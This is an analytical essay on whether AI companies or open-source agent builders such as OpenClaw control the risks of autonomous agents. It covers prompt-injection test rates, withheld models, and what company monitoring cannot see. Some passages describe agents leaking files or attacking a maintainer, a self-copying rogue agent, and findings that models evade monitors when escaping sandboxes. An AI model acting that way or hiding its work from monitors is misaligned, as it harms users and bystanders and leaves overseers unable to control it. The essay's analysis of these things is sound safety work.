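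The argument also depends on a single actor being able to cause a disaster. An agent that spread by itself and resisted removal might cause one, and so might an agent that helped someone make a weapon capable of mass killing. Most of the harms a home-built agent can cause are smaller, such as a deleted inbox or a stolen password. These harms add up, so every firm or hobbyist who takes more care prevents some of them. Even for the largest harms, one actor is enough only if everyone else's defences fail. The argument therefore relies heavily on Herd's claim that attack is easier than defence, for which he gave no reasons.

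The case that individuals undo company restraint is strong for a disaster that one person could cause with a widely sold model. A company that declines to build the agent does little to prevent such a disaster. The case weakens quickly as the disaster requires a better model or more people.

### From "virus" to Microsoft product

Hobbyists could weaken company restraint even if none of them caused a disaster. If they show that people want a product companies had considered too risky to sell, the companies may start selling it. Mowshowitz predicted something similar in 2023. He expected that Microsoft and Google would first offer tame tools that kept a person in the loop, and that economic pressure would then push people to give agents more and more authority.

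Microsoft is the clearest example. Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026) reports that in March 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told an investor conference that he could not launch OpenClaw because that "would be considered Microsoft launching a virus", though in the same answer he called it "a fantastic innovation". On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) announced Scout, an always-on agent that works across a customer's email, calendar and files without waiting for a prompt and is "powered by OpenClaw". Fortune's *Microsoft moves to remain AI's center of gravity* (2026) reported that Nadella brought Steinberger on stage at the company's developer conference.

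At Microsoft, a hobby project led directly to company work on agents. In an interview published by Microsoft, a long-time employee named Omar Shahine described building an assistant on OpenClaw in his spare time to handle his family's travel and reminders. He showed it to an internal AI group and got a new job bringing OpenClaw to Microsoft's office software. A colleague, Jakob Werner, had meanwhile written a desktop agent inspired by OpenClaw. Thousands of employees downloaded it within a couple of weeks, which gave Microsoft evidence that people wanted such a tool.

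*Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus.'* (Barry, 2026) quotes Zbyněk Sopuch, chief technology officer of the data security firm Safetica, who thinks the reversal shows that "competitive pressure will almost always win in the end". His company sells protection against this sort of risk, so he has an interest in the pessimistic reading, but leaked planning documents give it some support. They named the first phase of the rollout "Make people addicted" and described the intended users as workers who had never heard of OpenClaw and would never open a command-line terminal. OpenClaw had mostly attracted people who were comfortable with software, but a company the size of Microsoft can offer the same kind of agent to everyone else.

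OpenClaw changed what Microsoft was willing to sell, but the company kept much of its caution. Scout is more tightly controlled than what Nadella had said he could not launch. It has its own identity in the customer's directory, so administrators can trace what it does, and it can reach only the resources they have approved. Sensitive actions can require a person's sign-off. Microsoft treats the container in which the agent runs as untrusted and keeps the access credentials outside it, which is close to the design Pirch and colleagues recommend. The first release was experimental, and customers had to enrol in a preview programme, configure security policies and formally opt in. Microsoft also said it would contribute code to OpenClaw that lets organisations check whether their installations meet their security rules.

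One company's reversal is weak evidence about the industry. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) found Scout very similar to Gemini Spark, an agent Google was already offering to some subscribers, but the resemblance does not show that Google was following OpenClaw. Model companies also had their own reasons to extend their coding agents to office work. The hobbyists may have brought always-on agents to market some months sooner, which is a smaller effect than making companies sell something they would otherwise never have released.

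## The case that model companies still set the limits

Hobbyists may have brought always-on agents to market early, but they mostly built them on models that companies had trained and still ran on company servers. Defenders of company restraint base their case on this dependence. An agent's ability to plan a long task comes from the model, and so does its disposition to refuse a harmful request or to ask before deleting 400 emails. Few organisations can train a leading model, so their choices affect how everyone else's agents behave.

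Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* describes a model as one file of trillions of numbers, with new versions months apart, and an agent as ordinary software that its developers can adjust several times a day. That speed favours outsiders, and the essay credits a thousand early adopters with exploring ideas faster than Anthropic or OpenAI can absorb them. But it attributes the sudden usefulness of coding agents in late 2025 mainly to a model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. Steinberger published the first version of what became OpenClaw in the same month, though the timing may be a coincidence.

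### Four kinds of restraint

A company can withhold a model, withhold an autonomous product, train its models to be careful, or limit access through terms, price and monitoring. These choices leave a hobbyist in quite different positions:

| What the company does | What it means for a hobbyist | Does free code alone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds a model | Has to build on a weaker one | No |
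| Withholds an autonomous product | Has to supply the loop and tools | Yes |
| Trains the model to be careful | Gets an agent that refuses or asks more often | No |
| Limits access | Pays more, passes through checks, or loses the model | No |

OpenClaw can connect to any model its operator has an access key for, but it can't supply the key. A framework also doesn't change what a model learned in training, though the framework's instructions can sometimes steer the model around that training.

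### Models held back

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. These models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave early access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In one test, Mythos wrote a working attack on an already disclosed flaw at the core of Windows in 31 minutes. A hobbyist could have connected such a model to OpenClaw in minutes, but Anthropic would not sell hobbyists access to it.

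Anthropic released the model for general use on 9 June, in a restricted form called Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, a safeguard sends certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs this check before the model answers, so it still applies when an operator has turned off every approval prompt in OpenClaw. A model company would need to apply the Scientist AI guardrail in the same way.

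The safeguard also affects legitimate users. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate research would go to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a rough idea of how much this lowers performance in the later 5.2 versions. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Security researchers are presumably affected more, which is why Anthropic lets them apply for the less restricted model. OpenAI has a similar system for its models with strong hacking abilities.

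*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about withholding Mythos: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." By October, Anthropic was reporting that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Going by those dates, the restriction kept Mythos from the general public for about four months, and a close rival appeared about eight months after Anthropic first had the model. Defenders could use the delay to work on fixing the thousands of previously unknown flaws that Mythos had already found.

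Anthropic has since gone further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation and describes steps the company has taken on its own. One step was to pause the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

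People can keep running their existing agents during the pause, but they miss the next gain in reliability. That gain matters most on long tasks, and a better agent loop can only partly replace it.

A company can also withdraw a model after releasing it. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both new models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic was obeying an order, not showing voluntary restraint, but it was able to remove Fable 5 from every agent that used it. OpenClaw's maintainers do not have that much control over their own program. Operators could switch to an older Claude or a rival's model, but this left them with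 weaker agents for nineteen days.

### A browser agent held back for a year

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a limited group of customers a browser extension through which Claude could click, type and fill in forms. It used the pilot to work on prompt injection before a wider release. Willison (2025) reported that when the agent acted without approval, 23.6 percent of attacks succeeded across 123 test cases, and that new safeguards reduced this to 11.2 percent. Anthropic did not recommend using the extension in that mode. Willison called even the lower rate, about one attack in nine, "a catastrophic failure rate", and had trouble imagining how releasing such agents could be a good idea.

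A year later Anthropic released the extension to every paying customer and let it act without a person's approval at each step. By then the company had retired an earlier test, because no attack in it worked on its newest models any longer, and had moved to stronger attacks from professional testers. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports the results for attacks that reached the model:

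| Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, no added safeguards | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5, best safeguards of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| Opus 5, current safeguards | 0% |

The current safeguards are probes, which scan web content for planted instructions, and a classifier that compares each proposed action with the user's request. These percentages and the 2025 ones don't form a single trend because the attacks were different. New attacks may also succeed even if every attack in a fixed set fails, and Anthropic calls prompt injection a moving target.

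Holding the extension back did little to stop people from running unsupervised agents, as the hobbyist argument predicts. By August 2026, OpenClaw's users had been using free code to do so for more than half a year, with agents that read web pages and email. But most of the improvement in the table reached them anyway. Of the 17.6 percentage points between the worst result and the best, 13.8 came with the newer model, before Anthropic added any safeguards. A home-built agent can get that part, or something like it, by using Opus 5, but it does not get the extension's own check on each action. The newer model's share of the improvement could be different in OpenClaw, which gives the model other tools and access to far more of the machine.

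Anthropic's caution about the product was temporary. By October 2026 it was selling Claude Duet, an agent that works in the background. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Duet's Background Checks Draw on Subscribers' Plan Limits* (2026), Duet reviews a subscriber's connected accounts every few hours and can draft replies to email. OpenClaw's checks run more often, every half hour by default.

### Price and monitoring

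In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting flat-rate subscriptions cover OpenClaw and similar tools because agents running around the clock were straining its capacity, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, and OpenClaw's creator called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. By mid-June, however, outside apps could again draw on subscriptions, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026).

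Price limits an agent more when it has no paying owner. Second Thoughts considers it inevitable that somebody will release an agent with instructions to copy and modify itself. Such an agent would have to earn enough to rent a server and pay a model company for every step. It would compete for honest work with agents that can advertise openly and need no false identity, and in crime with established gangs, some of them protected by a state. The essay concludes that there may be little room for rogue agents while existing institutions remain in charge. A stolen access key would help a rogue agent until the key's owner noticed the bill. Falling prices will help it more. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, and its starting prices for Mythos 5.2 are $8 and $40.

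A company can also look for misuse because requests pass through its servers. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. For Mythos models, Anthropic by default requires customers to let it keep data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The company can then examine requests together, which helps it catch a harmful plan that an operator has split into innocent-looking parts.

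### The arithmetic with a shared model

The calculation about many actors assumed that each hobbyist's risk was fixed. Amodei objects to this way of thinking about AI in general, which he compares to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that the probability depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He runs a company that sells models, so he has an interest in the view that its choices matter. His objection is still a good one here, because the hobbyists share a model supplier.

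Take again 1,000 hobbyists with a 0.1 percent chance each of causing a disaster, which gives a 63 percent chance of at least one. Suppose that safer training halves the risk for each of them. The chance becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 ≈ 39%

To get the same result by persuasion, someone would have to convince 500 of the 1,000 to give up entirely. A company can get that result with one model release, without knowing who those people are.

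| What a new model does to each hobbyist's risk | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Doubles it, to 0.2% | 86% |
| Leaves it at 0.1% | 63% |
| Halves it, to 0.05% | 39% |
| Cuts it to a tenth, 0.01% | 9.5% |

Making all ten firms perfectly safe lowered the overall risk only from 67 percent to 63 percent. If better training instead halves the risk for both firms and hobbyists, the total falls to 42 percent. The first calculation covered what firms do with their own products but left out what they do to the model everyone shares. The top row of the table is also a warning, because a careless release would raise the risk for all 1,000 hobbyists at once.

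There is some evidence that changing the model can shift the risk this much. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran four models in one OpenClaw installation for *Your Agent, Their Asset* and found that, before any tampering, the rate of harmful actions ranged from 10.0 to 36.7 percent depending on the model. These actions were mistakes such as an unwanted refund or deletion, far less serious than disasters, so the result supports the argument that the choice of model affects risk more than it supports the argument's numbers.

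The calculation also assumes that everyone uses the safer model. If only 600 of the 1,000 hobbyists do, the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent instead of 39. Which hobbyists use it matters even more. Suppose that ten reckless people each have a 9 percent chance of causing a disaster, while the other 990 each have a 0.01 percent chance. The total risk is then about 65 percent. If the 990 use the safer model, which halves their risk, and the ten choose one trained to be less cautious, the total falls only to 63 percent. If an equally capable but less careful model is available, perhaps as a free download, careful training therefore does much less to prevent a disaster that one determined person could cause.

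### Harms that add up

For smaller harms, such as lost files and leaked messages, the total is the number of users multiplied by the average harm to each. Suppose that 100 million people use agents sold by companies and suffer one unit of harm each, while 500,000 people run home-built agents and suffer ten:

| | Users | Harm per user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company products | 100,000,000 | 1 | 100,000,000 |
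| Home-built agents | 500,000 | 10 | 5,000,000 |

Each home-built agent is ten times as harmful as a company agent, but company agents do twenty times as much harm overall. Making company agents 5 percent safer would therefore prevent as much harm as eliminating every home-built agent. The two totals would be equal only if each home-built agent were 200 times as harmful as a company agent.

The figures are invented, and different ones would change the ratio, but company products can reach so many more people that it is hard to choose realistic numbers that reverse it. On this calculation, even holding back a product has a large effect. The few people who will install free code can have the capability right away, while everyone else waits for the company's version, with whatever safeguards the company has added in the meantime.

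### Agent traffic pays

A company won't use its power to limit agents if it earns too much from them. Agents use far more computing than chatbots because they work for hours on text that nobody will read. Second Thoughts estimates that if 100 million desk workers used agents heavily enough to need Anthropic's top subscription at the time, they would bring in $240 billion a year. Competitors can also use one company's limits to attract its customers. When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would meter outside agents separately, OpenAI tried to win over Anthropic's heaviest users, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

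Amodei replies that competition also pushes companies toward safety. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concedes that his strategy works best for a company in the lead and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. His account of rivals' motives is hard to check from outside, but both Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict their models' most dangerous hacking abilities to vetted customers, which loses them some sales. The companies seem more willing to give up revenue by restricting a few dangerous abilities than by restricting agents in general, which are a large part of what they sell.

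### What a company cannot see

When a model company monitors an agent, it sees the text that the framework sends and the commands that the model requests, but not whether the operator's machine ran a command, whether anyone approved it, or whether the reported result is genuine.

Skills hide more because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a skill may contain a program that runs directly on the operator's machine without the model inspecting its code. The model requests the skill by name, and the company's records show an ordinary request even if the program deletes the operator's files. An operator can also divide a job among several suppliers so that none receives enough of it to recognise its purpose.

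Monitoring therefore works best on requests that look dangerous in themselves, such as a question about growing a pathogen. It is much weaker against everyday commands, such as forwarding a mailbox to another address, because the agent sends the model much the same text whether the address belongs to its operator's accountant or to a thief.

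## The case for open agent builders

A model company can't see much of what an agent does on its operator's machine. The people who build open agents want an assistant that its owner controls without company supervision, so they don't regard the company's limited view as a defect.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger says he had wanted a personal assistant since April 2025, but assumed the big AI laboratories were working on it and moved on. By November he was "annoyed that it didn't exist", so he connected WhatsApp to Claude Code in about an hour. The project's early slogan, which Padmanabhan quotes in *Your assistant, your machine, your risk* (2026), was "Your assistant. Your machine. Your rules." The foundation that now runs OpenClaw uses almost the same words, and wants to become "the Switzerland of AI", neutral ground for every model and laboratory.

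Nous Research's stated aim is more political. It wants advanced AI to be widely available and not reserved for a "privileged few", so its Hermes Agent runs on hardware the owner chooses.

Both projects leave the operator in control of the framework, which holds the agent's memory, its passwords and the choice of model. The operator can therefore change models and keep the rest, while someone whose assistant runs entirely on a model company's servers may have to start again when they switch.

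Neither aim depends on the agent being safe, and OpenClaw doesn't claim it is. In its longer security guide, OpenClaw called the software "both a product and an experiment" and told operators that no setup is perfectly secure.

### What the operator agrees to

The simplest defence of open agents is that adults may take risks with their own computers. Steinberger compares OpenClaw to running Claude Code or Codex with the permission checks off, and says every engineer he knows who works with agents already does this. According to its security plans, OpenClaw "should not pretend users do not own their own machines."

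This is a good argument if the worst outcome is a lost folder on the operator's own laptop. But operators usually agree to a goal without knowing the steps. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the writer told the agent to set up whatever software it needed to phone him, then went back to his article. Some time later, his phone rang. Padmanabhan describes a case from the project's own documentation in which a user casually asked for a list of the files in their home directory and the agent posted the whole list in a group chat.

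An operator's consent also doesn't easily cover other people. According to OpenClaw, an agent with the messaging tool can by default write across conversations and messaging services. When it announced version 2.0, OpenClaw gave the example of a brother who asks by text which iPad the operator bought for their father. The operator tells the agent to find the answer and send it to him. The brother probably doesn't mind, but he wrote to a sibling, and nobody asked him whether software could search the family's email to reply. Nor does anyone ask the people whose private messages an agent forwards to a model company, or the open-source maintainer whom an agent publicly attacked, though Willison noted doubts about how far that agent acted on its own.

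Under OpenClaw's approach, each agent should serve one trusted person. Its pairing codes stop strangers from giving the agent orders, which mainly protects the operator. To protect the strangers, the operator has to change the settings to restrict where the agent can send messages.

### The command-line warning and version 2.0

Early in 2026, a leading OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow told users on Discord that the software was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't understand how to run a command line, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network*. Steinberger gave the same advice to newcomers who asked him what a terminal was, but they installed it anyway.

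Being able to use the command line is a reasonable test of whether someone can consent to this risk, because a person who can't read a command can't tell what it will delete. For a long time, installing OpenClaw required that skill, since users had to download the source code, build it and start it by hand.

Version 2.0 removed most of that obstacle. According to InfoQ (2026), it made the browser application a primary interface and moved much of the setup into conversation with the running agent. OpenClaw's suggested first task is to have the agent watch an inbox for emails from a child's school, and a parent can now run it without ever seeing the command line that the agent has access to.

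This may be consistent with the warning. According to ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents*, Shadow said only that the tool was unsuitable for the general public "at this time". Seven months of security work followed. When Steinberger joined OpenAI, he also wrote in a public post that his next mission was to build an agent "even my mum can use", which would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) reproduces the post.

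The problem is that OpenClaw still ships with the sandbox and command approvals off by default. It describes the result as an assistant for a "trusted single-operator", and those settings are meant for the kind of operator Shadow had in mind. Turning approvals on would help a novice less than it might seem, because the novice would then have to judge the commands. Even experienced users stop reading them. OpenClaw's developers admit that approval prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that people switch them off after a few minutes to keep working.

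So the easier installation conflicts with the warning as long as newcomers get an expert's permissions. The project could fix this without making installation harder. It already publishes a restricted configuration that blocks shell commands and limits the agent mostly to messaging, and the installer could start newcomers with it. This would probably make the project less popular. The maintainers told GitHub in an interview that users had complained about tighter limits on the agent's workspace.

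### Open code and old copies

In OpenClaw's account of its security work, Steinberger answers people who call open agents reckless by saying that "Open is how we get to safe at all". Outsiders can read and fix OpenClaw's code, whereas they can test a closed product but not see or fix its code. One early researcher sent a fix along with his complaint, and Steinberger more or less hired him.

Reporting a flaw can also prevent similar ones later. OpenClaw's developers have written 148 rules, each based on an earlier report or review finding, that automatically check proposed changes for the same mistake. If a contributor's agent reintroduces an old flaw, these checks should catch it before a maintainer has to.

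However, publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it. On 27 August 2026, OpenClaw counted 647 entries in its own public list of security advisories and none in Hermes Agent's, though Hermes Agent's code is just as open. OpenClaw rightly warns against treating the counts as safety scores, and other organizations have published flaws in Hermes Agent. But the gap suggests that scrutiny depends on fame as well as openness, partly because finding a flaw in a famous project helps a researcher's career more.

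A security fix protects only the copies that receive it. It can put the others at greater risk, because an attacker can read the change and work out how to break the old version. OpenClaw checks for new versions at startup unless the operator turns that off, and by default an installation sends the foundation nothing else. This is good for privacy but leaves the foundation with little information about neglected copies.

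Some weaknesses come from how people set up an agent rather than from its code. Steinberger said he had been "screaming in the docs" that people shouldn't put OpenClaw's administrative interface on the public internet, but many did, as Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March. The instructions were public, like the rest of the project, but many operators evidently never read them.

### Small failures first

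In early 2026, OpenClaw users sent their agents to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some of the posts alarmed people, and strangers wrote to Steinberger in capital letters, begging him to shut it down. He replied that anyone could have built such a site, and told Fridman it was probably good that this had happened in 2026 rather than 2030, "when AI is actually at the level where it could be scary".

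This is Mowshowitz's argument from 2023 again, and it has support outside the project. Goldman (2026), in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University. He thought it was good that hobbyists were trying such agents first, because everyone would learn a lot before businesses tried them. He also advised the average user to stay away unless they wanted to be the subject of security research. These two remarks are consistent only if participants know they are in an experiment.

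Less than four months after he spoke, Microsoft announced Scout, with much tighter controls than OpenClaw's defaults. Microsoft's engineers might have added those controls anyway, but they had months of public failures to study, which is roughly the benefit claimed in the early-lessons argument.

New hobbyists are harder to reach than Microsoft's engineers. Somebody who installed OpenClaw in October missed the events of February, and won't search old Discord messages before connecting an email account. That person will reliably benefit from an earlier lesson only if a developer has built it into the software, as a check or a changed default. The lessons may also become outdated. People who see an agent fail by repeating the same web search learn about budgets and loops, but very little about a more capable agent that conceals what it is doing.

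### Goals and plans in plain language

In 2023, it seemed that agents of this kind would struggle to hide what they were doing. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that year that "language agents", which they said included AutoGPT and BabyAGI, made a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI much less likely.

Older methods trained a system to maximise a numerical reward, which could go wrong in strange ways. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent can take the instruction in English, and its model distinguishes stacking from flipping. The agent also stores its goals, beliefs and plans in files as ordinary sentences, so a person or a weaker AI system can inspect them and stop a dangerous plan.

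Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied this to an earlier estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, whose chain of probabilities, all conditional on the development of human-level AI, multiplied out to about 10 percent:

| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Large effect | Modest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
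| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All four** | **10%** | **0.05%** | **1.9%** |

The reductions are illustrative assumptions, so the final row shows only what would follow if they were right. The estimate also leaves out deliberate misuse, as with ChaosGPT, whose goal was readable but was written by its operator.

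Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered whether the model might develop a goal of its own and include it in the plans without revealing it. They thought this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers drive an agent, and it has no information about how the surrounding program works. Any long plan would have to go into the agent's memory, where people could read it. They also considered evidence that the reasons models give for their answers are sometimes not the real ones, but they did not find this problem when they ran similar tests on GPT-4.

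Steinberger deliberately broke the first of these assumptions with OpenClaw. He made the agent "very aware" of where its source code is, how the framework runs it and which model it uses, which is why it can modify its own software.

Newer models have weakened the rest of the argument. The UK AI Security Institute has since reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. A model that can work out a difficult step without writing it down needs a readable plan less, and any plan it writes may leave out important information.

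The 2023 argument is therefore best read as a fair description of weaker models. Readable files still have some use, because an operator who opens MEMORY.md may find an instruction an attacker planted or a mistaken rule the agent wrote for itself. But the operator has to open the file, and version 2.0 is bringing in people who are less likely to do so.

### Independence from large firms

The builders' most ambitious claim is that independence is a form of safety. If a few companies ran everybody's assistants, they would hold a large share of the world's private messages and passwords, and one company's bad decision would affect all its customers at once. Fable 5's nineteen-day suspension and Anthropic's sudden change to its subscription rules were concrete examples of this risk. An OpenClaw operator could respond to either by switching models while keeping the agent's memory and skills.

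Open agent builders are only partly independent of the large model companies. OpenClaw tells operators to use the strongest and newest model available for any agent with tools. Steinberger loves the idea of running everything locally, but warns that weak local models are "very gullible" and easy to take over through prompt injection. So the safest way to run an independent agent has been to rely on a large model company. Steinberger said he needed, among other things, "access to the very latest models and research" for his next project, and he went to OpenAI to get it.

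Funding raises a similar difficulty. OpenClaw points out that its rival, Nous Research, is a venture-funded company, reportedly worth $1.5 billion in July 2026, whose investors expect a return from paid Hermes plans. The company's portal may also turn customers' prompts and outputs into training data unless they switch on a privacy mode, although the self-hosted agent sends no usage data. "Pick the incentive you want pointed at you," OpenClaw advises. OpenClaw's own foundation sells nothing and has more than thirty partners and donors, so it depends less on any one of them. But they include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which have plenty to gain from a popular agent that sends work to their models and servers.

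Users who can leave a company can also avoid its safeguards. An operator who can switch models when the price goes up can also switch after a company blocks their account for fraud. If the software sends no information to its developers, they can't tell a careful owner from a criminal, and under the MIT licence they couldn't take it back from either.

These freedoms are easier to separate than builders imply in their slogans. An operator can keep the agent's memory and passwords and choose the model supplier, while every supplier still checks requests for help with biological weapons. That would limit the companies' power over ordinary users without removing oversight of the most dangerous requests. It works only while every sufficiently capable model is available solely through suppliers that run this check.

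## What developers and users of free agents stand to lose

A model company that blocks requests for help with biological weapons protects its own business as well as the public, because a scandal would drive customers away. People who give an agent away have no customers to lose, but most developers of well-known frameworks still have a reputation at stake, because their careers depend on what other programmers think of them. People who run or modify agents anonymously have less of a reputation at stake.

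### Future sales as a bond

A firm's reputation works like a deposit that it forfeits when it lets its customers down. The deposit is the profit it expects from people who still trust it. Suppose a firm expects $100 million in future profit and could save $2 million by skipping some safety tests. If skipping them adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a failure that ruins the business, the average cost is $5 million, so the firm does better to run the tests. If it adds only one point, the average cost is $1 million and skipping them pays. The firm takes care when:

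cost of care < extra chance of ruin without it × expected future profit

Reputation protects people only if customers notice a failure and blame the right firm. They will notice a wiped inbox, but they may never trace a fraud back to a message that an agent leaked a year earlier. Reputation protects people who aren't customers less well, because a stranger harmed by somebody else's agent has no business to take away from the firm.

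When Nadella compared launching OpenClaw to launching a virus, he was worried about how people would regard Microsoft. A free framework brings in no sales, so there are none to lose if the developer's reputation suffers. Nous Research is a partial exception because it sells subscriptions. Other developers need a reason besides sales to care about their reputation.

### Why programmers give code away

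In the early 2000s, the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole tried to explain why skilled people write software without pay. They argued that a programmer joins a project when the benefits outweigh the time it takes. Some benefits are immediate, such as having a tool the programmer wanted anyway, while job offers, investors' interest and the respect of other programmers come later. Lerner and Tirole called the desire for these later rewards the signalling incentive, because the rewards all depend on showing people what one can do.

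They expected the incentive to be strong in open source because outsiders can read each contribution, see who wrote it and judge how hard the problem was. With a company's product, outsiders can only guess who wrote which part.

Wage data give the theory some support. Hann and colleagues studied contributors to three Apache Software Foundation projects between 1998 and 2002, and found no pay rise for people who only contributed more. But contributors with a higher rank, which Apache awards on merit, earned 13 to 27 percent more. Employers apparently valued other programmers' good opinion of a contributor more than the amount of code. That standing is something like a firm's bond, except that the future income at stake is a salary.

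The public benefits only if careless developers are respected less, and the theory gives some reason to doubt that they are. Lerner and Tirole predicted that volunteers would neglect documentation, technical support and easy interfaces, because the people who benefit are mostly not programmers and can't do much for a programmer's career. Safe defaults have the same problem. A developer can show off a new ability in a short video, but not a setting that stops an agent from deleting an inbox. The users it protects may notice only that the agent asks more questions.

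People get attention for finding other people's mistakes. Fort announced in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that his company's automated system had discovered and fixed 15 flaws in OpenClaw. This work was useful, and it also advertised the company. Steinberger complains that every numbered flaw in OpenClaw is "a career trophy" for whoever reports it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of submissions that looked technical but contained nothing an attacker could use.

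Coding agents also make the signal less reliable. An employer learns little about a programmer from an accepted change that the programmer's agent wrote.

### Steinberger's career

Steinberger had more reputation to lose than most hobbyists because he was already an established founder when he started OpenClaw. In 2010 he founded PSPDFKit, which makes software for handling PDF documents, and he spent 13 years building it. The company raised $116 million in 2021, its first outside funding.

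The project still changed his career in under twelve weeks. People asked how they could invest, Meta made him an offer, and on 14 February 2026 he announced he was joining OpenAI. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but he had already built a company once and the prospect didn't excite him.

That same month, the security firm Depthfirst disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code on an operator's machine after a single click. SecurityWeek credited the project with recent fixes but described its security failings as the most consistent news about it. OpenAI still hired him, which is awkward for anyone who expects a reputation for carelessness to hurt a developer's prospects.

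One hiring can't show what employers reward in general. OpenAI may have thought that inventing such a product took rarer talent than securing it, and it had its own security engineers. But an ambitious programmer watching these events would reasonably have concluded that a popular, insecure agent could lead to a job at a leading laboratory.

Steinberger now has more people to answer to. He has said that OpenAI hired him but did not acquire OpenClaw, and that the foundation has sponsors rather than owners. According to OpenClaw, the largest donor is the University of Michigan, which has opened an institute for this kind of software. Sponsors can leave, and a serious failure would embarrass the donors, the partners and Steinberger's employer. OpenClaw therefore has much of the reputation that a firm would have to protect, but it gained this only after it became famous. Early users ran the software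 when the developer's own judgement was almost the only check on it.

### Flaws fixed and defaults kept

Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, OpenClaw received 1,309 security advisories, almost twelve a day. According to OpenClaw, its maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Reports labelled critical were the least reliable, and the maintainers rejected 95 of the 109. The real flaws included ways around the sandbox and mistakes in the approval process. Steinberger says that fixing them removed some features for ordinary users, and that most of the work addressed threats that arise only when several people share an agent.

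The project also arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to help check skills on ClawHub. But in one month that spring, the team closed more than 700 moderation cases, and about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged. Each false alarm takes up a moderator's time and loses an honest author some of the standing that volunteers work for.

Outside specialists then examined the code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, which confirmed 24 flaws:

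| Severity | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 16 |
| Low | 6 |

Several of the audit's findings came from permissions that got lost as a request passed through multiple steps. In other cases, OpenClaw checked one action and then carried out a slightly different one, or let a running task keep its access after somebody had revoked it. Version 2.0 includes fixes for everything the project could act on. The audit was part of an OpenAI programme in which engineers check findings before passing them to maintainers and then help write the patches. Few volunteer projects could pay for this work themselves.

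TechSpot reports that version 2.0 added masked prompts that keep passwords out of the conversation, and one-time approvals that expire if an automation starts behaving differently. But the sandbox stayed off by default. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, a sandboxed command in the usual set-up has no network access and cannot alter the system's own files. A business that wants this protection has to configure the sandbox, and can then run two commands to check that it is working.

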